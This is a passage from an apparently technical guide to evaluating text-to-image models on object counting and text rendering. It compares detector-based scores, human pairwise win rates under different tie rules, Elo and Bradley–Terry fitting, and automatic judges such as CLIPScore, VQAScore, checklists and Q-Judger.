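| Bounded Attention, two | .641 | .435 | .251 | .100 |

CountGen fell from .692 at counts 1–25 to .129 at 76–100, a loss of 81%. Its layout network was built for at most ten objects, so most of this test lies outside its intended range. It led on prompts with one category, while Bounded Attention led on prompts with two, perhaps because separate boxes help keep the categories apart. The commercial systems declined in the same way. On prompts with one category, none reached .75 at counts 1–25, and all scored .16 or below at 76–100.

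These four systems rank in the same order on the basic score, and their scores fall by nearly the same amount, from .722 to .160 for CountGen, so the weighting doesn't cause the decline. The choice of detector matters more. Replacing the three detectors with any one of them shifted the average score by at least .10, which is more than the .069 gap between CountGen and Bounded Attention at the lowest counts.

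Part of the decline could come from detectors missing objects in crowds. The collision model, in which objects drawn in the same place merge, would produce the same pattern. Human counts show that image models do fall far short of the number requested, at least up to 30 objects. When Yue and Vance asked five open models for 30 objects, the median number that people found ranged from 1.5 to 18. For requests above 30, the evidence is much weaker.

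### Why scores above 50 are stress tests

Wadhwa and colleagues checked the detectors on the 14,400 images in which their three annotators had counted the objects. There were 1,600 images from each system, spread equally over the four count ranges. The table shows the annotators' agreement with each other (kappa) and the correlation between the detectors' results and the annotators', where 1 is a perfect match.

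| Objects requested | Agreement between people | Correlation between detectors and people |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | .82 | above .80 |
| 26–50 | .58 | above .80 |
| 76–100 | .33 | about .40 |

There are no separate figures for 51–75. A correlation of .40 means that the human results account for only about 16% of the variation in the detectors' results. In this range, the people also disagreed so often that their consensus is a poor reference. As the requested number rises, the image model merges and crops more objects, the detectors miss more of the small ones, and people can no longer tell what to count as one object.

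For this reason, Wadhwa and colleagues treat scores for more than 50 objects as stress tests. A low score there shows that a system failed to produce a crowd the detectors could count, but it doesn't reliably estimate how many objects the system drew. The scores of .129 and .110 for 76–100 objects don't show that CountGen counts better than Bounded Attention.

Even below 50, a high correlation doesn't prove the counts are right. If a detector always found half the objects, its counts would correlate perfectly with human counts, but every correct picture would get a relative precision of 0.5. A tester who wants to report absolute accuracy also needs the average difference between the detector's count and the human count.

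Wadhwa and colleagues also tried 243 prompts from outside NumBench, 200 of them from CoCoCount, and the systems ranked in broadly the same order. No system scored above .67, although these prompts specify ten objects at most. The researchers present the prompts as natural language, but CoCoCount's also follow a template, so the results are little evidence of how the systems handle the longer and looser requests that people write.

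The commercial results also come from different dates between January 2025 and July 2026, so a gap between two companies may partly reflect when the images were made. The OpenAI images are among the oldest and came from DALL·E 3, so their results do not apply to the company's newer models.

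## Comparing two models with human raters

Human raters can compare two models' images side by side without a target string, a confidence threshold or a list of known objects, and they can judge qualities that no program measures well. But the win rate depends heavily on the question they are asked, the rule for ties and the choice of prompts, so it means little to a reader who doesn't know all three.

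*Imagen 3* (2024), Google's evaluation of the model of that name, is a useful example because the team described nearly every step. Raters compared images to judge general quality, but counted objects directly. Newer models have long surpassed the ones in the study, so its scores are out of date, but Google still rates its image models side by side.

### The Imagen 3 protocol

The team compared Imagen 3, Imagen 2, DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6, Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL in all 15 possible pairs. Raters answered only one question per comparison, so that their judgment of one quality wouldn't affect their judgment of another.

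| Quality | What the rater saw | What the rater decided |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | two images and the prompt | which image they would rather get from such a tool |
| Prompt–image alignment | two images and the prompt | which image better captures the intent of the prompt, ignoring defects and style |
| Visual appeal | two images only | which image is more appealing |
| Detailed alignment | two images and a reference photo | which image's content is closer to the photo |

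The team asked the first three questions on three prompt sets: GenAI-Bench (1,600 prompts from professional designers), DrawBench (200 prompts) and DALL·E 3 Eval (170 prompts).

On GenAI-Bench, Midjourney v6 and DALL·E 3 tied on overall preference, with Midjourney winning 49.9% of comparisons. Raters who saw only the images chose Midjourney 65.9% of the time, while those who judged how well the images matched the prompt chose DALL·E 3 51.2% of the time. Asking raters only for their overall preference would have missed the large difference in visual appeal.

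Raters didn't know which models they were comparing. The team shuffled which image appeared on the left for every rating, so a rater who tends to pick the left image adds noise but doesn't favour either model. Raters who found two images equally good could choose "I am indifferent".

Each combination of model pair, question and prompt set received 2,500 ratings, spread evenly over the prompts. The team chose that number to balance cost and reliability. Fifteen pairs and ten combinations of question and prompt set would need 375,000 ratings, but the team collected 366,569, from 3,225 people of 71 nationalities.

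The team also limited how much any one person could influence the result. Nobody took part in more than 10% of the studies, and each rater supplied about 50 ratings, or 2% of a study's total, so each study had about 50 raters. With only ten raters, one person with unusual taste would have five times as much influence.

Detailed alignment used 1,000 prompts averaging 136 words, and raters in pilot tests struggled to check every detail against so much text. Because these prompts were captions of real photographs, the team showed raters the photographs instead. Testers who use long target texts face the same difficulty and could show raters a correctly typeset copy next to the two images. In its examples, *UltraText Bench* presents the target text with the whole image, which shows where the letters are placed, and full-resolution crops that show their shapes.

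Some prompts produce no image because a safety filter blocks them. For *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), Amazon dropped any prompt that triggered a filter in either model. Its win rates therefore cover only prompts that both models accepted. Testers who do the same should report how many prompts they dropped.

### Why the team counted objects directly

The Imagen 3 team considered scores from 1 to 5 hard to calibrate, because one person may give a 4 where another gives a 3. Comparing two images avoids this problem, since a rater only has to rank them. But people can count objects reliably without a second image, so the team tested counting with GeckoNum's exact-number prompts and its question about how many objects an image contains.

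| Model | Images with the right number |
|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 58.6% |
| DALL·E 3 | 46.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 45.5% |
| Midjourney v6 | 42.6% |
| Imagen 2 | 38.3% |
| SDXL | 20.5% |

These numbers are meaningful on their own. Imagen 3 was the best of the six models but still got about four images in ten wrong. The direct count also showed that its accuracy was 51.6 percentage points lower on prompts for five objects than on prompts for one.

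Direct counts are also easy to compare across studies. In GeckoNum's results, DALL·E 3 scored 45.2% and Midjourney v6 scored 42.5%, both within a point of the figures here. Both studies come from Google DeepMind and may share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between independent teams would be. Stable Diffusion 3 scored 40.0% in GeckoNum, 5.5 points lower than here, perhaps because the teams used different versions of the model.

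### What a win rate means when raters can tie

Developers treat ties in different ways when they compute a win rate. Suppose 100 raters compare models A and B. Forty prefer A, 25 prefer B, 20 find both images good and 15 find both bad.

| Rule | Calculation for A | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties count as nothing | 40/100 | 40% | 25% |
| Each tie counts as half a win | (40 + 17.5)/100 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
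| Ties are dropped | 40/65 | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| Only good ties count as half a win | (40 + 10)/100 | 50% | 35% |
| Net preference | 100 × (40 − 25)/100 | +15 | −15 |

The same votes therefore give A a win rate anywhere from 40% to 61.5%. *HY-WU (Part I)* (2026), a study of image editing, counts every tie as half a win. This rule is the most convenient because the two models' rates always add up to 100%, and 50% means they are even. *DCText* (2025), which presents a method for drawing text, drops ties from its significance tests. Dropping ties shows only which model wins when raters see a difference, and it makes a rare difference look large.

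In *Wan-Image* (2026), Alibaba's Wan team gives each model half a win when both images are good and nothing when both are bad. The win rate therefore reflects absolute as well as relative quality, and a model can score below 50% even when it wins more often than it loses. In the example, A scores 50% despite leading by 40 votes to 25.

*Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports net preference, which is wins minus losses as a percentage of all comparisons. Halving it and adding 50 gives the win rate with ties counted as half a win, so a net preference of +15 is a win rate of 57.5%. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) gives the model a "relative win rate" of 1.17% against Seedream 4.0. This must be a net preference, equal to a win rate of about 50.6%, because an ordinary win rate of 1.17% would mean losing nearly every comparison.

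In the *Imagen 3* results, the two win rates in each pair add up to 100%, so the team must have either dropped the "indifferent" votes or split them evenly. They didn't specify which in the published method. Publishing wins, ties and losses separately, as Amazon did, lets readers apply any rule they like.

Some studies combine votes before computing a win rate. In *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), three trained assessors judged each pair independently and the majority decided the result. If every assessor has a 60% chance of preferring A, the majority prefers A with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or 64.8%. Majority voting makes a lead look bigger, so a win rate based on it isn't comparable with one based on single votes.

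### What a win rate hides about accuracy

Counting shows how much information a win rate loses. Imagine perfect raters who compare two images only on whether each shows the right number of objects. If just one is right, it wins. If both are right or both are wrong, they tie. When a tie counts as half a win and the models' accuracies are *a* and *b*, A's expected win rate is

win rate = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2

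For Imagen 3 and DALL·E 3, this is 0.5 + (0.586 − 0.460)/2, or 56.3%. If the tester drops ties instead and the two models' errors are independent, the rate is *a*(1 − *b*)/(*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)), or 62.4%.

| Accuracy of A and B | Win rate of A, ties as half | Win rate of A, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 55% | 77% |
| 55% and 45% | 55% | 60% |
| 15% and 5% | 55% | 77% |

So a 55% win rate could describe two models that nearly always count correctly or two that nearly always fail. Dropping ties separates the middle row from the others but still gives the best and worst pairs the same score. A buyer who needs exactly six chairs in a catalogue picture would want a model from the first pair and should avoid the last pair.

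### Elo scores and the Bradley–Terry model

Fifteen pairs of models produce fifteen win rates, which are hard to read as a ranking. The Bradley–Terry model summarises them by giving each model a positive strength π. The probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = π_A/(π_A + π_B)

A model with a strength of 1.5 beats one with a strength of 1 in 1.5/2.5, or 60%, of comparisons. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A's predicted odds against C are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a win rate of 69%.

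To fit the strengths, software looks for the values that make the observed votes most likely. It can start with a strength of 1 for every model and repeat this update until the values settle:

π_i = W_i / Σ_j (n_ij/(π_i + π_j))

W_i is the number of comparisons that model *i* won, with ties usually counted as half a win, and n_ij is the number of comparisons between models *i* and *j*. If a test has only two models and A won 60 of 100 comparisons against B, strengths of 1.5 for A and 1 for B satisfy the formula, because 60/(100/2.5) is 1.5.

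An Elo score puts the same strengths on a logarithmic scale, R = 400 × log₁₀(π) plus a constant. The formula for the win rate then becomes

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The Elo system comes from chess, where a player's score changes after every game because players improve and decline. An image model with fixed settings doesn't change, so it makes more sense to fit the scores to all the votes at once. The order of the votes then has no effect.

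On GenAI-Bench, Imagen 3 had an overall preference score of 1,098 and Stable Diffusion 3 had 1,047. The 51-point gap gives Imagen 3 a predicted win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−51/400)), or 57.3%, and the observed rate was 57.8%. Predictions for the other pairs with Imagen 3 were nearly as close.

| Opponent of Imagen 3 | Elo gap | Predicted win rate | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 51 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
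| DALL·E 3 | 70 | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| Midjourney v6 | 71 | 60.1% | 58.0% |
| Imagen 2 | 157 | 71.2% | 69.9% |
| SDXL | 238 | 79.7% | 77.7% |

A single score per model can't represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The close fit in the table suggests that cycles weren't a serious problem in this study.

Only the gaps between Elo scores are meaningful. In December 2024, the Imagen 3 team added five outside models and an improved version of Imagen 3 to the test. The original version's overall preference score fell from 1,098 to 1,053 on the same prompts, because the scores in each test average 1,000 and the new pool contained more strong models. The gap between the original Imagen 3 and SDXL barely changed, from 238 points to 236, partly because the team seems to have reused some of the earlier ratings.

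Comparing all eleven models with each other would have taken 55 pairs. The team instead gave each new model a provisional score by comparing it with the original Imagen 3, then compared every model with the four just above and the four just below it, which takes 34 pairs. The skipped pairs are the least useful to rate, since the result between the best and worst models is predictable.

### How many ratings a comparison needs

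If the 2,500 ratings for one pair are independent, the 95% interval around an observed win rate of 57.8% extends 1.96 × √(0.578 × 0.422/2500), or 1.9 percentage points, either side. Near 50%, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven Elo points, so an interval of ±2 percentage points is about ±14 Elo points.

Ratings of the same prompt aren't independent, though, because everyone who rates a prompt sees the same mistakes. The tester therefore divides the number of ratings by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, as in a counting test with several images per prompt. Here *m* is the number of ratings per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. DrawBench has 200 prompts, so 2,500 ratings give 12.5 per prompt. If ρ is 0.2, they are equivalent to 2,500/3.3, or about 758, independent ratings. The interval for a win rate near 50% widens from ±2 points to ±3.6. On GenAI-Bench, with about 1.6 ratings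 per prompt, it widens only to ±2.1.

The value of 0.2 is an assumption for illustration, and a tester should measure the effect by bootstrapping over prompts. The effect matters for reading the *Imagen 3* results. Imagen 3's lead over Stable Diffusion 3 on GenAI-Bench, 57.8% to 42.2%, is almost certainly not due to chance, but its lead on DrawBench, 50.9% to 49.1%, could easily be.

Adding raters to the same prompts narrows the interval less and less. With 200 prompts and a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of ratings is worth at most 200/0.2, or 1,000, independent ones, which gives an interval of about ±3.1 points. *Seedream 2.0* (2025) reports over 500,000 comparisons, with more than 30,000 for the average model. If those 30,000 were independent, the average model's overall win rate would have a margin of about 0.6 points. The prompt set is called Bench-240, and if that means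 240 prompts, the margin at the same assumed correlation would be closer to 2.8 points. The extra votes would make the win rate on those prompts more precise, but they would not show how the models do on other prompts.

Tencent's Hunyuan team used 1,000 prompts and more than 100 professional raters, and generated only one image per prompt with each model. HunyuanImage 3.0 had net preferences of 14.10% against its predecessor, 5.00% against GPT-Image, 2.64% against Nano Banana and 1.17% against Seedream 4.0. Counting each tie as half a win, these are win rates of about 57.1%, 52.5%, 51.3% and 50.6%. If there were one independent verdict per prompt, the 95% margin of error on each win rate would be at most 3.1 points, and smaller with many ties. The lead over the predecessor is clear, the lead over GPT-Image is borderline, and the leads over Nano Banana and Seedream 4.0 are too small to establish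 an order.

Professional raters make large samples expensive. In *TASTE*, a study of AI-generated graphic design, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) paid designers about $90 an hour. One group of five designers made 1,920 comparisons each in about 13 hours, or 61 cents per comparison. At that price, 2,500 ratings for each of 15 pairs would cost about $23,000 for one question on one prompt set.

### Asking only about the text

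Several developers have asked raters about the text alone. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) evaluated Stable Diffusion 3 with Parti-prompts, an existing public prompt set. Raters saw two images and answered separate questions about aesthetics, prompt following and typography. The typography question was "Which image more accurately shows/displays the text specified in the above description?" The instructions told raters to prefer accurate spelling and ignore everything else.

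Esser and colleagues report that raters preferred their largest Stable Diffusion 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, to the leading models of early 2024 on all three questions. Their more informative comparison was between images that model made with and without T5-XXL, which is much larger than its other two text encoders, both CLIP models. The model can run with only some of its encoders because the team switched off each one at random 46.3% of the time during training.

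| Question | Win rate without T5 | Equivalent Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 50% | 0 |
| Prompt following | 46% | −28 |
| Typography | 38% | −85 |

The aesthetics question alone would have shown no loss. The typography result fits the evidence that a text encoder has to supply spelling information. The comparison isolates the encoder's effect because the rest of the model stayed the same.

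The 38% win rate doesn't measure how often either version spelled the text correctly. Ties could also make the gap between the versions look smaller than it is. If half the pairs were equally accurate and raters split them evenly, the version without T5 would have won only 26% of the pairs where accuracy differed.

Raters for *DCText* answered the question "Which image renders the text more accurately", which explicitly covered spelling, legibility and completeness. They compared images from the new method with those from one of three others, including unmodified FLUX. The team used a one-sided binomial test, which gives the probability of at least that many wins if raters chose at random. For example, 60 wins in 100 decided comparisons has a probability of about 2.8%. *DCText* beat all three methods on text accuracy, with a probability below 0.01% for each. Its lead on image quality was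 significant over only one of them.

Two smaller studies from 2026 also asked raters about text. In one, *InnoText* (2026), 15 people compared a new model with AnyText2 on 100 cases, half of them edits of existing images. They judged text accuracy, aesthetics, background consistency and overall preference, and the new model won more than 78% of the comparisons on overall preference. The text accuracy question covered both whether letters were well formed and whether they were correct, so a win on it doesn't show which improved.

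In *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (2026), ten people looked at four images at once, in random order, and picked the one with the most accurate text. One image came from Qwen-Image-2512 and the other three from systems trained to render text better. The table shows how often each system won.

| System | Share of first choices for text accuracy |
|---|---|
| New method (TextDART + SCANNER) | 46.8% |
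| Reward training with TextPecker | 22.5% |
| Qwen-Image-2512, no extra training | 21.3% |
| Reward training with OCR software | 9.4% |

With four images to choose from, a model no better than the others would win 25% of the time, so 46.8% is a clear lead. The Bradley–Terry model extends to this case by dividing a model's strength by the sum of all four strengths to give its chance of winning. Under this model, the new method would beat the untrained model in 46.8/(46.8 + 21.3), or about 69%, of head-to-head comparisons. The system trained with OCR software did much worse than the untrained model. This suggests that optimising an automatic score can make human raters like a model's images less, although ten raters are too few to settle how general the effect is.

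Large developers now publish separate Elo scores for text rendering. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), for the model better known as Nano Banana Pro, reports scores from human raters but does not include the question they were asked or the prompts.

| Model | Text rendering | General text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 1198 ± 18 | 1094 ± 16 |
| GPT-Image 1 | 1150 ± 14 | 1025 ± 9 |
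| Seedream 4 | 1019 ± 13 | 1011 ± 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 997 ± 10 | 1037 ± 8 |
| Flux Pro Kontext Max | 854 ± 13 | 907 ± 9 |

GPT-Image 1 leads Gemini 2.5 Flash Image by 153 points on text, which predicts a win rate of 71%, but trails it by 12 points on general images, which predicts 48%. Someone using the general column to choose between them for posters would pick the model that is weaker at text. The same card describes Gemini 3 Pro Image as poor at small text, long paragraphs and full pages, even though it leads the text column.

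By June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 was ahead on text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) reports that GPT-Image-2 scored 1178 ± 16 for editing text in an existing image, against 1107 ± 10 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, a gap that implies a win rate of 60%. On general text-to-image prompts, GPT-Image-2 led by 42 points, which implies a win rate of about 56%.

*Boogu-Image-0.1* describes an in-house arena with text rendering as one of three categories. The 1,200 prompts cover short, medium and long requests in the voices of 27 kinds of user, from novices to professionals. Annotators voted for A, B, "tie good" or "tie bad", and learned the models' names only after voting. On text, the version of Boogu-Image that rewrites the prompt before drawing clearly beat the version that doesn't. The team attributes this to the rewritten prompt, which spells out the exact words to draw.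 If so, raters were partly comparing how well each system chose the words, and a prompt that already contains the exact words would remove that advantage.

The arena collected a little over 4,000 votes on nine models. Nine models make 36 pairs, so each pair got about 111 votes, or 37 in each category. With 37 votes, the margin of error on a pair's win rate is about 16 percentage points either side. The Bradley–Terry scores are more precise than that because each model's score draws on its results against all eight others, but small gaps in a single category are still unreliable.

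### When both models spell the words correctly

As models improve, both images in a comparison more often have the correct text. Suppose model A spells the sign correctly in 98% of its images and model B in 96%, their errors are independent, and raters have to pick one image. Only A is right in 0.98 × 0.04, or 3.9%, of pairs. In 94.2% of pairs, both images are right or both are wrong, so raters can't choose between them by spelling.

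If raters prefer B's colours and lettering and choose it in 70% of those tied pairs, A wins 3.9% + 0.3 × 94.2%, or about 32%, of all comparisons. B wins the other 68%, although it makes twice as many spelling mistakes. A tie option solves this only if raters use it, and a rater who is asked about the text and sees two correctly spelled signs may still pick the one with the nicer lettering.

*TASTE* provides some evidence that raters agree only moderately even when judging whether text is correct. Ten professional designers compared designs from FLUX.2 [max], GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. They saw the prompt for up to twenty seconds before the images appeared. Five designers judged typographic craft, such as fonts, spacing and alignment. The other five judged whether the requested text was present, correctly spelled and in line with the brief. Neither group could choose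 a tie.

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that two designers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.224 for correct text and 0.119 for craft, so two designers agreed on about 61% of pairs when judging correctness and 56% when judging craft, while chance would give 50%. Agreement on correctness was the highest of the study's nine questions, but still low for something as easy to check as spelling.

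The most likely reason is that these models often spelled the text of a flyer or logo correctly, so the designers chose on other grounds. This is a guess, because the study doesn't report spelling accuracy. The question also referred to the brief, which left room for taste. Across all nine questions, the five designers split three to two on 46.6% of pairs. Random votes would split that way 62.5% of the time, so the designers did share some preference, but in nearly half of the pairs one designer changing their vote would have reversed the result.

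### Choosing between a comparison and a count

Win rates are useful for evaluating text because a rater can weigh a misspelled price against an ugly but correct one, notice a duplicated line, and recognise that a letter with a broken stroke is still legible. An exact-match score treats all failures alike, but if two models both fail to render a 2,000-character page correctly, raters can usually tell which came closer.

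This advantage is weaker for counting. When a prompt asks for four cats and the two images show three and five, neither is closer, so raters will probably choose by looks. When it asks for thirty, a rater has to count the cats in both images to compare them fairly. Recording only the winner loses most of that information, whereas a tester who records the counts can later use them to compute a win rate, an average error or exact-count accuracy.

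The work of direct scoring also grows more slowly with the number of models. Six models need six sets of counts, but 15 sets of comparisons to compare every pair, and 20 models need 190 sets of comparisons. Adding a model later takes only one new set of counts, while giving it an Elo score requires comparisons with several older models and shifts the other models' scores.

Raters can check spelling by transcribing the text in each image, just as they check counting by counting the objects. For *FontUse* (2026), a study of fonts in generated images, two people independently transcribed each image, and the team computed the character error rate against the target string. *UltraText Bench* warns against relying on high human ratings for quality, which don't establish that every character is right.

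Accuracy scoring and pairwise comparison work best in sequence. A tester can first have people count the objects or transcribe the text in every image and report the share that are correct. Raters then compare only the pairs in which both images passed, so their votes reflect style rather than spelling. The tester should also report how many pairs were left, because a model that rarely passes is judged only on its few successes.

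## Replacing human raters with an automatic judge

Google's Imagen 3 comparison took over 366,000 human ratings, and every new model needs thousands more. An automatic judge, a model that scores an image or picks the better of two, is much cheaper. For this, testers use image–text similarity scores, models that predict human votes, and vision-language models that answer questions about an image. A judge that agrees with people about images in general may still be poor at checking spelling and counts.

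### Image–text similarity

CLIPScore uses CLIP, a pair of networks that learned from captioned web pictures. One turns an image into a list of numbers, *v*, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length, *t*. In training, CLIP learned to give a picture and its own caption similar lists, and a picture and someone else's caption different ones. To score an image, the tester computes the cosine similarity between the image's list and the prompt's:

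similarity = (*v* · *t*)/(|*v*| × |*t*|)

CLIPScore is this number times a constant, with negative values set to 0.

A misspelled sign barely changes CLIP's score. In training, CLIP only had to tell the right caption from many unrelated ones, and recognising a bakery with a sign is usually enough for that. Wei and colleagues point out that CLIP treats a caption as a "bag of words", so it confuses a boy below a bee with a bee below a boy. Swapping the numbers in "three cats and two dogs" should cause the same error.

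### Models trained on human preferences

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 learned from pairs of images in which a person had picked the better one. The network gives each image a score *s*, and the predicted chance that people prefer A is

P(A beats B) = e^(s_A)/(e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with e^s as the strength of a single image instead of a whole model. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded votes as likely as possible.

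In the earlier bakery example, the attractive picture reading FRESH BRAED won 75% of the votes against a dull picture with the right spelling, counting the tie as half a win. A preference model that predicts this vote correctly must score the misspelled picture ln 3, or about 1.1, higher. *UltraText Bench* also notes that these models can favour an attractive image with wrong text because their training doesn't require them to read every character.

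*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that preference and accuracy can diverge. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to maximise HPSv3, a newer preference model that learned from about a million pairs, raised the HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered a checklist score for following the prompt by about 14%. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 8% but did not raise either of the two preference scores they tracked.

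People didn't always like the results of such training either. Raters chose a version trained on PickScore and the checklist together over one trained on ImageReward 95.5% of the time. A preference model can therefore predict even people's preferences poorly once developers have optimised images against it.

### One question about the whole image

A VLM can take the prompt into account in more detail. VQAScore is the probability that a VLM answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), which introduced it, compared the scores with human ratings from 1 to 5. Both favoured DALL·E 3 in nearly all skills except negation. The raters agreed with each other fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72).

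Another approach is to ask the VLM for a mark out of 100. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the prompt asked for eight bottles and the image had ten. The VLM gave it 85, and correctly stated both numbers in its explanation. They attribute such generous marks to the question, which includes the full prompt and so encourages the VLM to find what the prompt describes. That may explain some cases, but here the VLM had counted correctly. The question didn't specify how many points to deduct for a wrong count, and a tester who needs exact counts would have given the image 0.

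### Imagen 3's test of automatic metrics

The *Imagen 3* team checked three metrics against its own human ratings of how well images matched their prompts. The metrics were CLIP similarity, a version of VQAScore that used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gecko, which breaks a prompt into questions for a VLM. (Gecko is a different tool from the GeckoNum counting prompts.)

The test covered all 15 pairs of six image models on each of two prompt sets. Human ratings determined whether each pair was a win, a loss or a tie, and a pair counted as a tie when the confidence interval for the win rate included 50%. A metric was right if it gave the same result.

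| Metric | DALL·E 3 Eval, pairs right | GenAI-Bench, pairs right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 43.3% |
| Gecko | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 73.3% |
| VQAScore with Gemini | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 80.0% |

CLIP got more than half the pairs wrong. VQAScore got only two more pairs right than Gecko, too small a difference to tell which is better. Between them, VQAScore and Gecko reversed the winner and loser only once. In five of its six errors, VQAScore picked a winner where the human raters had a tie.

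Gecko and VQAScore gave the same result about 72% of the time, and in those cases they matched the human raters 94.4% of the time. That is one error in a sample of roughly 20 pairs, so the true rate of agreement with human raters could be anywhere from about 75% to 99%. Still, the result suggests that evaluators could save money by using two different judges, accepting the results on which they agree, and paying people to rate only the other pairs.

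The test has two limitations for measuring text or counting. The raters judged how well images matched the whole prompt, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about spelling. The six models also included weak ones such as SDXL, which are easy to distinguish from the leading ones.

### Long prompts

An automatic judge's agreement with people can drop sharply when prompts get long. *TIT-Score* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces LPG-Bench, a set of 200 prompts that average over 250 words. Thirteen models generated 2,600 images from these prompts, and 15 annotators compared pairs of images for how closely they followed the prompt. Excluding ties left 12,832 pairs.

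| Judge | Pairs on which it matched people |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 48.5% |
| HPSv2.1 | 49.3% |
| PickScore | 49.4% |
| ImageReward | 50.8% |
| VQAScore | 58.2% |
| LMM4LMM, a VLM trained as a judge | 59.2% |
| TIT-Score | 66.4% |
| TIT-Score with a language model | 66.5% |

CLIPScore and the preference models did no better here than chance, which is 50%. This is probably in part because CLIP's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens, fewer than these prompts contain, and PickScore and HPSv2 are both adapted from CLIP. Even without that limit, a single vector can't hold much of a page's detail.

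TIT-Score, the team's own method, asks a VLM to describe the image without showing it the prompt. Either a text model or a language model then scores how similar the description is to the prompt. Hiding the prompt keeps it from biasing the description, but if the VLM writes only "several chairs," the description can't be used to check whether there are six.

The team also asked VLMs directly for a score. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on 56.5% of pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B on 4.1%. The paper attributes the low figures to unstable scoring, but random scores would match people on about 50% of pairs, and reversing the choices of a judge that was wrong 96% of the time would make it right 96% of the time. Most likely, Qwen gave both images the same score in most pairs, and the calculation counted these ties as errors. If so, the scale is too coarse to separate the images.

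A judge that is weak on single pairs can still rank models well, because averaging over 200 prompts reduces random errors. TIT-Score's ranking of the 13 models had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking, compared with 0.63 for VQAScore and −0.16 for CLIPScore. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as scoring one model's style too high.

### Checklists

A checklist replaces one broad question with many narrow ones. For "a bakery sign reading FRESH BREAD with three loaves below", the checklist could ask whether the sign reads FRESH BREAD, whether there are exactly three loaves, and whether they are below the sign. A picture with three loaves below a sign reading FRESH BRAED fails the first item and passes the other two, however good it looks.

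Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *UniGenBench++*, applied this to 600 prompts with one to ten items each. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the image, the prompt and a description of each item. For every item it returned a yes or no and a short explanation, which lets a person check the reasoning. The score for a skill is

score = items of that skill that passed / all items of that skill

Quantity and text each have their own score. On short English prompts, GPT-4o scored 92.8 overall and Seedream 4.0 scored 87.4, but Seedream led on text, 94.0 to 89.2.

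Ten weak open models, including SDXL and Kolors, got the same text score of 1.15%, or one in 87. They probably all passed the same item, either because almost any image passes it or because the judge passes it by mistake. Testers can find such items by listing the ones that every model passes.

Ban and colleagues made some questions depend on the answers to others. If the answer to "Is there a chalkboard?" is no, every question about the chalkboard's text fails automatically, so a model can't earn points for text on some other surface. Their 310 prompts came from real requests on a public voting site and average about 430 words and 30 questions each.

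To check the judge, a person answered all 1,810 questions about 100 images, one for each of 100 other prompts. Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer on 93.0% of the questions, and Qwen3.5-27B on 91.9%. Because there was only one annotator, some of the disagreements may be that person's mistakes. The images came from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, whose errors are probably easier to spot than those of the stronger models in the final test.

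A judge that answers 93% of questions correctly is accurate enough for an average over many questions, but not for a verdict on a whole image. If its errors are independent, it answers all 30 questions about an image correctly only 11% of the time (0.93³⁰).

Scores also depend on which model writes the checklist questions. When GPT-5.4 wrote them instead of Gemini 3 Pro, every system's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, though no system moved by more than one rank. Checklist scores are therefore comparable only if the questions are the same.

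### Q-Judger

Gemini can change or disappear, so UniGenBench++ also trained a judge that anyone can run. The judge learned from about 300,000 of Gemini's judgements and was tested on 75,000 more. A high score on that test shows that it imitates Gemini, including Gemini's mistakes.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba criticise this approach in *Qwen-Image-Bench* and instead trained their judge, Q-Judger, on human labels. They built it from the company's VLM Qwen3.6-27B. Eighty annotators with art-school degrees labelled more than 130,000 prompt-image pairs without knowing which model had generated each image, and at least three people scored each pair.

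Q-Judger marks an image on up to 56 criteria, giving 0 for a clear defect, 1 for a pass and 2 for excellent work. The scoring converts these marks to 0, 60 and 100, then averages them. A model would get 60 if it passed every criterion without excelling at any, or if it excelled at 60% of them and failed the rest. GPT-Image-2's overall score of 64.7 on Chinese prompts therefore doesn't mean that 64.7% of its work was right.

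On a separate set of images, senior reviewers rated 18 models from 1 to 10. The rank correlation between Q-Judger's overall scores and the reviewers' was 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English ones. With 18 models, a correlation of 0.92 means a typical model is about two places from its human rank. Correlations for five broad qualities ranged from 0.86 to 0.92. None of these correlations shows how reliable Q-Judger is on text accuracy, which separated the models more than any other criterion.

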